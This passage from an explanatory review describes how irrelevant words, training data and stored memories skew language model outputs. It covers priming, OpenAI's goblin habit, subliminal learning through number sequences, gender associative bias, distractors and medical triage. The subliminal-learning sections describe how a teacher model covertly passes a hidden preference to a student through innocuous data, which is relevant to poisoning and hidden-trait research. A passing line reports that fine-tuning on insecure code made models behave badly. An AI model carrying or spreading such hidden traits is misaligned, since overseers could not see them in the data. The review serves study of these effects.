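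The researchers would then search for entrainment heads using only random words as contexts, as in "Promotion. What color are mangoes on the inside?", because a search on related facts could also select heads that carry associations, as the "Berlin" example shows. With the selected heads switched off, "yellow" should lose most of its advantage. If "school" kept its advantage, the model would be using largely separate heads for copying and association, and removing entrainment heads would do little to reduce leakage. If "school" also lost its advantage, the same heads would be involved in both copying and association. The researchers would also need to switch off the same number of random heads for comparison, and to check that the model could still answer "What colour is a school bus?"

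## Associations added by later training

A word that a model learned in later training is harder to remove than one in the prompt, because training changes the weights, which every conversation shares. Developers may train a model further to add new information, give it a particular style, or make it follow instructions. Instruction tuning tends to increase leakage in general, but later training can also add specific new associations. In priming after learning, a newly trained word or fact appears in answers on unrelated subjects, even though nothing in the prompt mentions it.

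### One odd text about vermilion

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured this effect in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts to shuffled words. One text for "vermilion" describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and ends by linking joy with the colour.

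The researchers trained a model on each text separately. The text filled one of the eight places in a batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update, for 20 consecutive batches during instruction tuning or 40 during further training on Wikipedia. They then gave the model unfinished sentences on the same theme. After training on the text about joy, a model described the colour of polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also used "vermilion" to describe sand and human skin.

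The priming score compares the keyword's probability before and after training:

priming score = average over the test sentences of [P(keyword) after / P(keyword) before]

Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.001% to 0.1% in a sentence about sand and from 0.01% to 0.2% in one about polluted water. The ratios are 100 and 20, which average to a score of 60, but the model would call sand vermilion only about once in 1,000 completions. A high score alone therefore doesn't mean users would notice anything. Sun and colleagues also had the model write ten tokens at a time, and the keyword appeared more often in the output.

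The score counts only the keyword, so a model that started calling sand "scarlet" after training on the vermilion text would score nothing. It therefore measures something closer to contextual entrainment than to the link between "yellow" and "school bus". Sun and colleagues suggest that later work could also count synonyms and related words.

The spread was much weaker across themes. Training on a text about vermilion only slightly changed the word's probability in sentences about countries or jobs. The model behaved as if it had learned that "vermilion" is a good answer to questions about colour, a far broader lesson than a claim about joy.

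### Why surprising texts spread further

Before training, the researchers took eight measurements of each text, including its length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword where it appeared in the text. When this probability was below about 0.001, training on the text made the model more likely to use the keyword in other sentences, but there was very little priming when it was higher.

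The pattern appeared among texts with the same keyword. Those texts share their test sentences and starting probabilities, so the pattern can't simply result from rare words' probabilities having more room to rise. It also held in three model families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. However, all the versions tested are now old, and the Gemma and Llama models had only 2 billion and 7 billion weights, respectively.

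The pattern was clear after only three appearances, even when the text appeared in just one batch in 20. Training the model on a second odd text with a different theme at the same time did not change the priming from the first.

One possible explanation is that a surprising keyword requires a bigger change in probability. Raising its probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 multiplies it by almost 100,000, while starting from 0.1 multiplies it by only about 10. The bigger change might also raise the keyword's probability in other sentences. If so, priming should grow as the model memorises the text. Sun and colleagues tested this over the first five weight updates and found that priming grew with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. They say the mechanism is still unknown.

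They also put the same texts in the prompt instead of training on them, introducing each as a strange new story that was true. A keyword's initial probability then predicted priming much less well, although the relationship was still somewhat visible for a few words, such as "electrician". This result concerns how well priming can be predicted, so it doesn't establish that a prompt causes less priming overall.

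### Two ways to limit the spread

If a keyword's low probability causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce priming. The first remedy does this by rewriting the text with "stepping stones", related words that lead up to the keyword. For example, one original text claims that ripe bananas are vermilion. The new version contrasts the claim with a banana's usual yellow, then mentions "a bright red-orange color" before naming vermilion. This makes the keyword much easier to predict without changing the false claim.

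Sun and colleagues used stepping stones to rewrite 48 texts, the four that had caused the most priming for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, because the texts were chosen for their extreme scores, but simple rewording and adding consequences of the claim both reduced priming less than stepping stones did. The score measures only how far the keyword spreads, such as "vermilion". The rewriting shifts some of the surprise to "red-orange", so the test would not detect it if that colour spread instead.

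The second remedy leaves the text alone and edits the weights:

1. Train the model on the text as usual.
2. Compare every weight with its value before training.
3. Undo the largest 8% of the changes and keep the rest.

This reduced the median priming score in PaLM 2 by 96%, while the model's memory of the text stayed largely intact. Undoing only 4% of the changes had a mild effect. The method also worked in Gemma and Llama. Sun and colleagues report that the two remedies reduced priming by 50% to 95% overall.

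Sun and colleagues discovered by accident that priming fell when they kept only a set of smaller changes to the model. Keeping only the largest 15% of the changes had preserved both the memory of the text and the priming, as they expected from earlier work. Either set seems to be enough for the model to remember the text, but priming in other sentences depends mostly on the large changes. Nobody has explained why, though Sun and colleagues see a possible connection with clipping, a privacy technique that limits how much one example can change a model.

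The discarded changes also include some of what the model learned from the other seven examples in each batch. The model did not get worse at predicting Wikipedia text, but that is a fairly coarse check on a model in the middle of instruction tuning.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar spread in the company's models, which began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

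OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, but the part OpenAI quotes doesn't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

During reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned creatures. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, those with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

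This explains the goblins in Nerdy answers but not the third that appeared in other answers. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion without it. This would be expected if training had raised the logit of "goblin" by a similar amount in every context, since adding a fixed amount to a rare word's logit multiplies its probability by about the same factor everywhere. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

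OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without the personality. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, which suppresses the word without changing the model's weights.

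Outsiders can't check this account, because OpenAI hasn't released the models or the training data. It is still useful evidence that the effect is not confined to small models and deliberately odd texts. "Goblin" spread because training rewarded it repeatedly, rather than because a single text made a surprising claim, as in the vermilion experiment.

### From old bird names to old facts

Training can make a model repeat words from the training text, as with "vermilion" and "goblins". It can also bring out associated ideas that never appear in that text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, Marcus describes a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on outdated bird names began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it treated the electrical telegraph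 as a recent invention.

Copying can't explain why the model mentioned the telegraph, since the training examples were about birds, but association could. In the model's original training text, outdated bird names presumably appeared mostly in old books, alongside other old-fashioned language and beliefs. If the model predicts all of these partly from a shared representation of old writing, fine-tuning could make the bird names more likely by strengthening that representation, which would make the rest more likely too. This would be a counterpart, in the weights, of semantic leakage, with the bird names playing the role of "yellow". This is only a plausible reading, and it may or may not apply to related work in which fine-tuning on insecure code made models behave badly in general.

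### A preference passed on through numbers

In these examples, a reader who looked through the training data could at least guess what had spread. Subliminal learning removes even that possibility. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a liking for an animal to another through lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

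1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Have the teacher continue thousands of number sequences, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. Discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

Some student models then name cats much more often than before, in answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The preference can also extend to related concepts. Students whose teachers preferred wolves often chose "wolverine", and those whose teachers preferred dragonflies often chose bees. The usual scoring method misses these answers because it only searches for the name of the teacher's preferred animal.

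Marcus calls subliminal learning an extreme form of semantic leakage. The comparison is loose, because leakage depends on a word's meaning, and the number 087 has no obvious connection with owls. Subliminal learning also changes the student model's weights, so its preference remains when the prompt contains no numbers.

The transfer is far from universal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that it is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, but cites recent work that achieved transfer between different models with more varied training questions. Cloud and colleagues found strong effects in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but found them for only a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1.

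They also showed that the result depends on how the student is trained. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

The constant α sets the strength of the addition, and the rank, r, limits its complexity. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full training would adjust 16 million numbers, whereas LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. A liking for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

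The system prompt mattered just as much. In this test, the teacher models favored wolves, and the students were Qwen models trained at rank 8 with one of three system prompts. The default prompt begins "You are Qwen", and another replaced the model's name with ChatGPT and the developer's with OpenAI. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves.

| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
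|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The system prompt alone seems to change how often a model mentions wolves, so the figures are best compared within each column. In every column, the student trained and tested with the same prompt has the highest share, and the other two have similar shares.

Nief and colleagues then switched on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, which recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Switching it on everywhere except at that word produced very little of the effect. The student had apparently linked its new preference to a name present in both training and testing, much as a model stores facts about a person under the person's name. With no system prompt, the effect depended on the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a conversation.

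### The token-entanglement explanation

None of this explains why numbers should carry a liking for owls in the first place. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, a blog post from 2025, proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. Their explanation has three steps:

1. The instruction to love owls makes the teacher more likely to produce "owl".
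2. This also makes an entangled number such as "087" more likely, so it appears more often in the sequences.
3. Training the student to produce "087" makes "owl" more likely too.

A token's logit is the dot product of the model's final internal state and an output vector for that token. The proposed cause is that these vectors can't all be at right angles to one another, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and each vector has only a few thousand numbers.

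In an invented example with two numbers per vector, "owl" is (1, 0) and "087" is (0.6, 0.8). Moving the internal state by the "owl" vector raises the logit of "owl" by 1 and that of "087" by 0.6. Moving it by the "087" vector raises the logit of "087" by 1 and that of "owl" by 0.6. The increase of 0.6 is the same in both directions, as steps 2 and 3 require.

Zur and colleagues tested the idea without any training. They told Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain animal and looked for the numbers that became most likely. Then they told the model to love the number instead. With "You love the number 23", the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. With "087", "owl" rose from 1% into the top five answers. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning. Some animals worked with both methods, and some with neither.

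In the number sequences from the original study, most animals' entangled numbers appeared more often in the data from that animal's teacher than in the data from other teachers, as step 2 predicts. But entanglement of rare tokens doesn't explain all of the transfer. In a further test, the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, could use only tokens with a probability above 5%, and the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. If the transfer had depended entirely on unlikely numbers such as "087", it should have almost disappeared.

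### Challenges to entanglement

Prompting a model with a number may work for reasons that have little to do with training on thousands of them. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues traced subliminal learning to "divergent tokens", the places in a sequence where the teacher and an unbiased model would predict different digits. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded these tokens from the student's training, the effect disappeared. They argue that the transfer doesn't require entanglement across the whole vocabulary.

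*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested whether overlap between output vectors predicts the result of the prompting test. For 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens, it compared the similarity of the animal's and number's output vectors with how likely the model was to name the animal after being told to love the number. The average correlation was 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 in the 70B version, so the overlap accounts for roughly 4% and 1% of the variation, respectively. It is a poor predictor in general, though it may matter for a few striking pairs.

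He also copied the model's internal state at the answer from one number prompt into another. Copying it halfway up the network barely affected the 8B model's answer, but the 70B model's answer mostly followed the copied state. This suggests that in the larger model, most of the number's effect on the choice of animal is present long before the output vectors are used.

Another problem is that Velmurugan found no positive link between numbers and animals in two small Qwen3 models. These models split a number like "087" into separate digits, so the number has no output vector of its own that could overlap with that of "owl", and he had to score the digits in sequence. The splitting may not be the reason for the result, because the models differ from Llama in many other ways. He also stresses that his tests used models with fixed weights and can't identify what happens during training.

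An informal post, *Was it owl a dream*, questions how the entangled numbers were chosen. In published data from Zur and colleagues, an instruction to love peacocks raised the logits of all the numbers by about 9, while an instruction to love octopuses raised none of them. The top number for an animal may therefore just be the one that rose most in a shift affecting every number. An equal shift would leave the numbers' relative probabilities unchanged, so a list of numbers would carry no information about it. The post is based on one night's work with a very small model, and its author calls the results inconclusive. A reader's comment on the post suggests a simpler reason for the best-known pair, that "087" looks like "OWL" spelled in digits. If so, the model could have learned that link from ordinary text, though this doesn't explain the link between 23 and cats.

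Entanglement probably plays some part. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when number sequences carry a preference, entanglement has a causal effect but is not the dominant cause.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

Hu and colleagues offer a broader account that doesn't depend on particular pairs of tokens. An instruction to love cats slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for every number it writes. Suppose someone has the sequences and the original model, and tries out different system prompts to see which one predicts the sequences best. For a prompt s,

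average loss with s = loss with the teacher's own prompt + mismatch(s)

The mismatch is zero if s leads to the same predictions as the teacher's prompt and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, the teacher's prompt would therefore give the lowest loss, and Hu and colleagues argue that under mild conditions no other prompt could match it. In this sense, the numbers determine the instruction about cats, even though no person could find it by reading them.

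They built a method, SALVE, to find such a prompt. It first replaces the system prompt with a block of adjustable numbers and trains them until the model predicts the sequences well. Then it asks the model to state its system prompt in words, builds up the reply sentence by sentence, and keeps the wordings that give the lowest loss. From number sequences generated by a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B, SALVE recovered a prompt about an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Across four animals, the recovered prompt named the right one in 18 of 20 attempts. Of the eight existing methods they compared with SALVE, one recovered the right animal in 7 attempts and the other seven never did.

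SALVE also named the animal in some cases where students trained on the same data had not acquired the preference, so the information was in the data and these students must have failed to pick it up. Hu and colleagues suspected that the usual LoRA training was the cause and tried two changes meant to make it easier for a student to learn something equivalent to a system prompt. One added meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, and the other trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens. Both strengthened subliminal learning and produced it in models that had shown no sign of it before. The second result in particular suggests that the effect depends less on LoRA than the title of the paper by Nief and colleagues implies. They could not examine the OpenAI models in which the effect is strongest, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

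## Where associations lead to wrong or unfair outputs

Mistakes matter more when a model guesses a person's gender, states a fact, solves a problem or advises a patient than when it prefers cats or keeps mentioning goblins. Irrelevant text can change all of these more serious answers, either through association by meaning or through distraction. If association is the cause, the answer should move in a predictable direction, so "yellow" should favour school buses over fire engines. Almost any added text could cause distraction, which has no particular direction.

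### Walking past a cosmetics store

Chen and colleagues found that Henry's love of koalas affects a model's guess about Michael's food, then applied the same idea to gender. They tested for associative bias, in which a concept in the text triggers a stereotyped answer about a person it doesn't describe.

They chose 124 concepts with a gender stereotype, such as a hardware store, ballet and rugby, and 21 without one, such as a coffee shop. To check their labels, they compared each concept's word vector with the vectors of words such as "she" and "he". All 124 fell on the expected side, though some only barely. Each concept then appeared in two kinds of prompt:

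| Condition | Prompt | Control prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Someone shopped at a cosmetics store. | Someone shopped at some store. |
| Indirect | Someone walked past a cosmetics store. | Someone was walking down the street. |

Each condition had four wordings. The nine models from the koala experiment either completed "The gender of the person is likely" or answered an equivalent question, ten times per prompt.

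In the indirect condition, female-associated concepts raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, merely mentioning a concept shifted the answers 73% as much as having the person engage with it.

The four base models showed the same bias before they were asked about gender. After the first sentence alone, Chen and colleagues found that the log-odds shifted towards the stereotyped pronoun by an average of 0.66 in the indirect condition and 0.81 in the direct one, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9 and 2.2. If "she" and "he" had been equally likely after the control sentence, "she" would have a probability of about 66% after a sentence about someone walking past the store and 69% after one about someone shopping there.

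The shifts were much larger for female-associated concepts. These are averages over the four models:

| Log-odds shift towards the stereotype | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Female-associated concepts | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| Male-associated concepts | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Part of this difference comes from the control prompts. In the indirect condition, even the neutral concepts shifted the odds towards "she" by 0.11 to 0.23, depending on the model. Subtracting 0.2 from the female figure and adding it to the male one would give about 0.7 and 0.6, which are much closer together.

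Female- and male-associated concepts appeared in the same sentences and pushed the answers in opposite directions. This is strong evidence of association, because neither prompt length nor general distraction can explain the result. In the indirect condition, 119 of the 124 concepts shifted the odds in the stereotyped direction.

It is harder to say how much of the influence is undue. Women probably make up most of a cosmetics store's customers, so a person who shopped there is more likely than average to be a woman. Chen and colleagues hold that an unbiased model should decline to guess or treat all genders as equally likely, which is a rule about fairness and not an estimate of who shops there. Walking past the store is much weaker evidence, but some other indirect prompts contain clues. One mentions an online advertisement for the store, and advertisers often target people by gender. Another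 mentions a friend's occupation, and people often have friends of their own gender. "Someone waited for a bus in front of a cosmetics store" is a better test because it has fewer such clues. The published figures combine all four wordings, so they can't show how much the clues contributed.

Gonen and colleagues had already suspected that many known biases were cases of semantic leakage. If a model writes that "she" works at a hospital as a nurse and "he" works there as a doctor, the pronoun has influenced the job. The newer results show that a place or an activity can also influence the pronoun, even when the text doesn't attribute it to the person. Bias tests would miss such cases because they usually attribute the stereotyped concept to the person in question. But the prompts were only one or two sentences long, and none asked for a decision. The results therefore don't show whether a cosmetics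 store in the background of a long reference letter would change how a model describes the applicant.

### When one part of a question overrides another

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. The close link between "North Korea" and Kim outweighed the word "singer", which should have ruled him out. This error is called "knowledge overshadowing", a term from the team's earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), which describes how some conditions in a question can override others.

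Overshadowing differs from semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word has too much influence. In overshadowing, the dominant words are relevant, as "North Korea" is to the question here, but a decisive word has too little influence. The two can occur together, and Gonen and colleagues suggest that leakage might lower a model's accuracy by drawing its answer away from the parts of a question that matter.

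A model affected by overshadowing answers as if the decisive word were missing. For example, "Happy New" should lead to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". A model that has seen the first phrase far more often may respond mainly to "Happy" and write "Happy Groundhog Year". Zhang and colleagues measure this with a relative hallucination rate:

R = share of rare prompts that get the common answer / share of common prompts that get the common answer

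If a model writes "Year" after "Happy New" in 95 of 100 attempts and after "Happy Groundhog" in 38 of 100, R is 38/95, or 0.4.

To find the cause, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. This let them control how many statements supported the common answer for each one that supported the rare answer, from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1. They found that R rose with the logarithm of this ratio, P:

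R = α × log(P / P₀)

In this formula, α and P₀ are constants that depend on the experiment. Each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to R. If R were 0.1 at a ratio of 5 to 1 and 0.2 at 10 to 1, it would be 0.3 at 20 to 1. A model can't make the error more than 100% of the time, so the formula only describes the range tested.

R also rose when the decisive part made up less of the prompt. In the prompt about North Korea, for example, "singer" is one token out of seven. Larger models made more of these errors too, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to larger models' tendency to compress what they learn into general patterns. But the models, which had between 160 million and 13 billion weights, came from several families, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

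Because the researchers set the ratio themselves, the experiment is good evidence that an imbalance in the training data causes these errors, even when every training statement is true. It shows that a strong link is enough, whatever created it, but not that meaning is involved, since random tokens have none. The researchers also examined OLMo, whose training data are public and consist of natural text, and found that frequent facts tended to override rarer ones. This result is only a correlation, but it agrees with the controlled experiment and with the older finding that models sometimes name Toronto as the capital of Canada.

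### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Mathematics problems are convenient for testing whether irrelevant text distracts a model, because adding it doesn't change the correct answer. The best-known early study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school problems, in thousands of variations.

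In one of the problems, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the model has to calculate her yearly spending on soap. The correct answer is $48, for six bars. The added sentence is about Maria's neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. OpenAI's Codex, an older model built for writing code, answered $48 without the sentence and $96 with it. With a different prompting method, it calculated as if Maria bought soap every 10 months and answered $960.

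When prompted to reason step by step, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with an added sentence. It solved only 6 of the 100 problems with every added sentence in the test. Some sentences did more damage than others:

| Added sentence | Codex's accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the topic of the problem | 63.1% |
| On another topic, such as someone's shoe size | 80.7% |
| About someone connected to a person in the problem | 68.3% |
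| About an unconnected person | 76.6% |
| With a number of similar size to those in the problem | 70.2% |
| With a number of very different size | 74.6% |

An off-topic sentence lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and an on-topic sentence lowered it by another 18. The extra drop could come from the related meaning, or from on-topic sentences looking more like part of the problem. School problems rarely include a number the pupil doesn't need, so using every number is a reasonable habit, but here it leads to errors. The wrong answers don't show which explanation is right, because $960 is no closer in meaning to shampoo than $48 is.

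The choice of problems may also have exaggerated the drop in accuracy. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one prompting method had solved, so they may have included some lucky successes that any change of wording might have turned into failures.

A better control would lengthen the problem without adding anything distracting. *TEMPER* (2026) includes one, though it rewrites the problems in an emotional style instead of adding irrelevant facts. Emotional versions lowered accuracy, while wordier neutral versions barely changed it, whatever the length of the original problem. The loss was under 3 percentage points for emotional versions slightly shorter than the original, and the shortest versions improved accuracy by about 2 points. So the emotional content had an effect that length can't explain. But anger and joy aren't associated with any particular number, so a wrong sum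 can't show an association the way "eucalyptus" does.

Irrelevant statements in a problem can make models choose the wrong steps more often and make more arithmetic mistakes, according to Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They generated problems from diagrams of the necessary steps, so they could control exactly how much irrelevant material each problem contained.

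### Reasoning models

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that models that write out their reasoning before answering kept their accuracy high on the 2023 test, even when they reasoned at length. The researchers therefore wrote new tests with an easy question whose answer was always 2. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking for the number of fruits, with up to five irrelevant passages in between, such as statements about probability or pieces of computer code.

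All the models were nearly perfect on the versions with mathematical distractors when they did little or no reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors and to about 80% with code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, though its reasoning was also shorter.

DeepSeek R1 had the most dramatic result: with five mathematical distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts at each question to 30% on its longest. But the model chose how long to reason in this test, and a mistake may itself make an attempt run longer. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning instead, R1's accuracy stayed roughly the same. Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning in both tests, so the evidence that longer reasoning causes the errors is much stronger for Opus 4.

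The written reasoning suggests how this happens. Models mentioned the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then returned to the details and tried to use them all. The passages also suggested calculation as a method, because they contained details such as a probability or a loop in a program. This resembles the influence of a misleading clue more than a link between two concepts.

One variation does point to association. Gema and colleagues worded the same trivial question like a famous paradox. In the test where they set the amount of reasoning, o3 did better with more distractors. They suggest that o3 associates a familiar paradox with a difficult problem, and that the extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise. If so, the error resembles overshadowing, because a well-known pattern hides an easy question.

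Related and unrelated distractors can be compared directly in NoisyBench, a test by Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*. They added a random document, a random chat history or a passage written to resemble the task to questions from 11 existing tests. These are three of the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Test | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Passage resembling the task |
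|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| MuSiQue (questions about several documents) | 87.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 37.4% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 60.5% |

A related passage did no more harm than a random one on the mathematics test, but it did far more on the other two tests. However, another language model wrote these passages for each question, and a passage that resembles the question may suggest a specific wrong answer. It would then be misleading evidence, which is different from an irrelevant word with strong associations.

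In Lee and colleagues' bias results, Gemini's score fell from 94.0% to 60.5% with passages resembling the task, and by 4 or 10 points with random material. They wrongly cite the larger fall as evidence that random distractors alone are enough to undermine a model's safe behaviour.

The reported drop of up to 80% is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and uses the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. The model scored 0.8% on one test of tool use in a shop. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the drop is about 45%, which is still large. Models that worked as agents, using tools over several steps, did better than plain models on clean prompts but worse when distractors were present.

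Users may not notice when irrelevant text makes a model less accurate. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. With the passage, the probability of a correct answer fell from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the explanations were just as coherent, so someone who judged an answer by its explanation would not see that it was more likely to be wrong.

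### Medical advice

A patient's message to a doctor contains many details that shouldn't affect treatment. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that language models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did when the patient's stated gender or the writing style changed but the clinical content stayed the same.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later made a larger comparison of triage decisions, which determine how much care a patient needs. For each case, a model or physician decided whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician in person, or have a test or referral. The researchers rewrote the cases in up to four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the language more colourful, or making it more hesitant. Before changing the gender, they excluded cases where it was medically relevant.

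On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three physicians 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians did so 90.5% of the time. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16, while the physicians' score changed much less.

A rewrite might have changed the medical facts by accident, which would justify a different recommendation. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after the rewrite. The table gives the average change in accuracy over the four kinds of rewrite, in percentage points:

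| | In-person visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians look stable in this table mostly because the analysis dropped the cases where their majority answer changed. The models' losses are more informative. MedGemma, a model made for medicine, had the lowest overall score on the original cases but changed the least, so accuracy on clean descriptions is a poor guide to stability. All five models are well behind current models.

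These results show that the models are sensitive to wording, but they don't establish an association, because accuracy alone doesn't show which way the recommendations moved. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting often made this more common. An anxious or dramatic message might make a model treat the case as more urgent, much as an angry phone call can darken the mood of a story. But the pattern differed between models. Under some rewrites, for instance, Qwen's mistakes on self-care were more often harmful than excessive. A direct test would keep the symptoms fixed, vary only how alarmed the patient sounds, and check whether the models recommend more care when the patient sounds more alarmed.

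The gender rewrites could be tested in a similar way. If a model recommended fewer scans whenever the patient was a woman, this would suggest a learned stereotype. A fall in accuracy after a gender swap wouldn't be enough to show this, because it could equally come from changes in both directions. In Llama and Qwen, tone caused more instability than gender did.

### Stored memories in unrelated answers

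In all of these studies, the researchers put the irrelevant material into the prompt, but chatbots now add some themselves. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can store facts about a user from earlier conversations, and they usually insert these memories as text at the start of a new one. The model can then draw on them just as it draws on "yellow".

Suppose a chatbot has stored that a user failed several exams at school, and the user asks how to treat a sprained wrist. If the chatbot compared recovering from the injury with retaking an exam, that would be an example of what *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls cross-domain leakage. The benchmark has 200 tests for this, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories, some from unrelated parts of the user's life. Another language model rated how inappropriately each answer used the memories. A separate set of 100 tests checked whether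 models used relevant memories.

The median failure rate for leakage among 18 models was 53%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Failed to use relevant memories fully |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok-4 | 86% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91% | 12% |

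GPT-4o leaked little from its memories into unrelated answers, but it also often failed to use memories it should have used. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, so a model can keep memories out of unrelated answers and still use them when they are relevant. Reasoning had no consistent effect. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 leaked less than the ordinary version, while that of Qwen3 leaked more.

The failure rates are much higher than a user would encounter, for two reasons. First, each model answered three times and failed the test if even one answer leaked. If every answer had the same independent chance of leaking, a failure rate of 53% would mean that about 22% of answers leaked, since 1 − 0.78³ is about 0.53. Second, the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They then confirmed the combinations on models not used in the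 search, and people checked that each one was realistic. The tests are therefore useful for comparing models, but they give little indication of how often leakage happens in ordinary use.

There is fairly good evidence that the content of the memories matters. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped the memories at random between tests, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. If any list of personal facts were equally distracting, swapping should have made little difference. However, the search exaggerates this contrast because it selected the original pairs, but not the swapped ones, for their tendency to cause failures.

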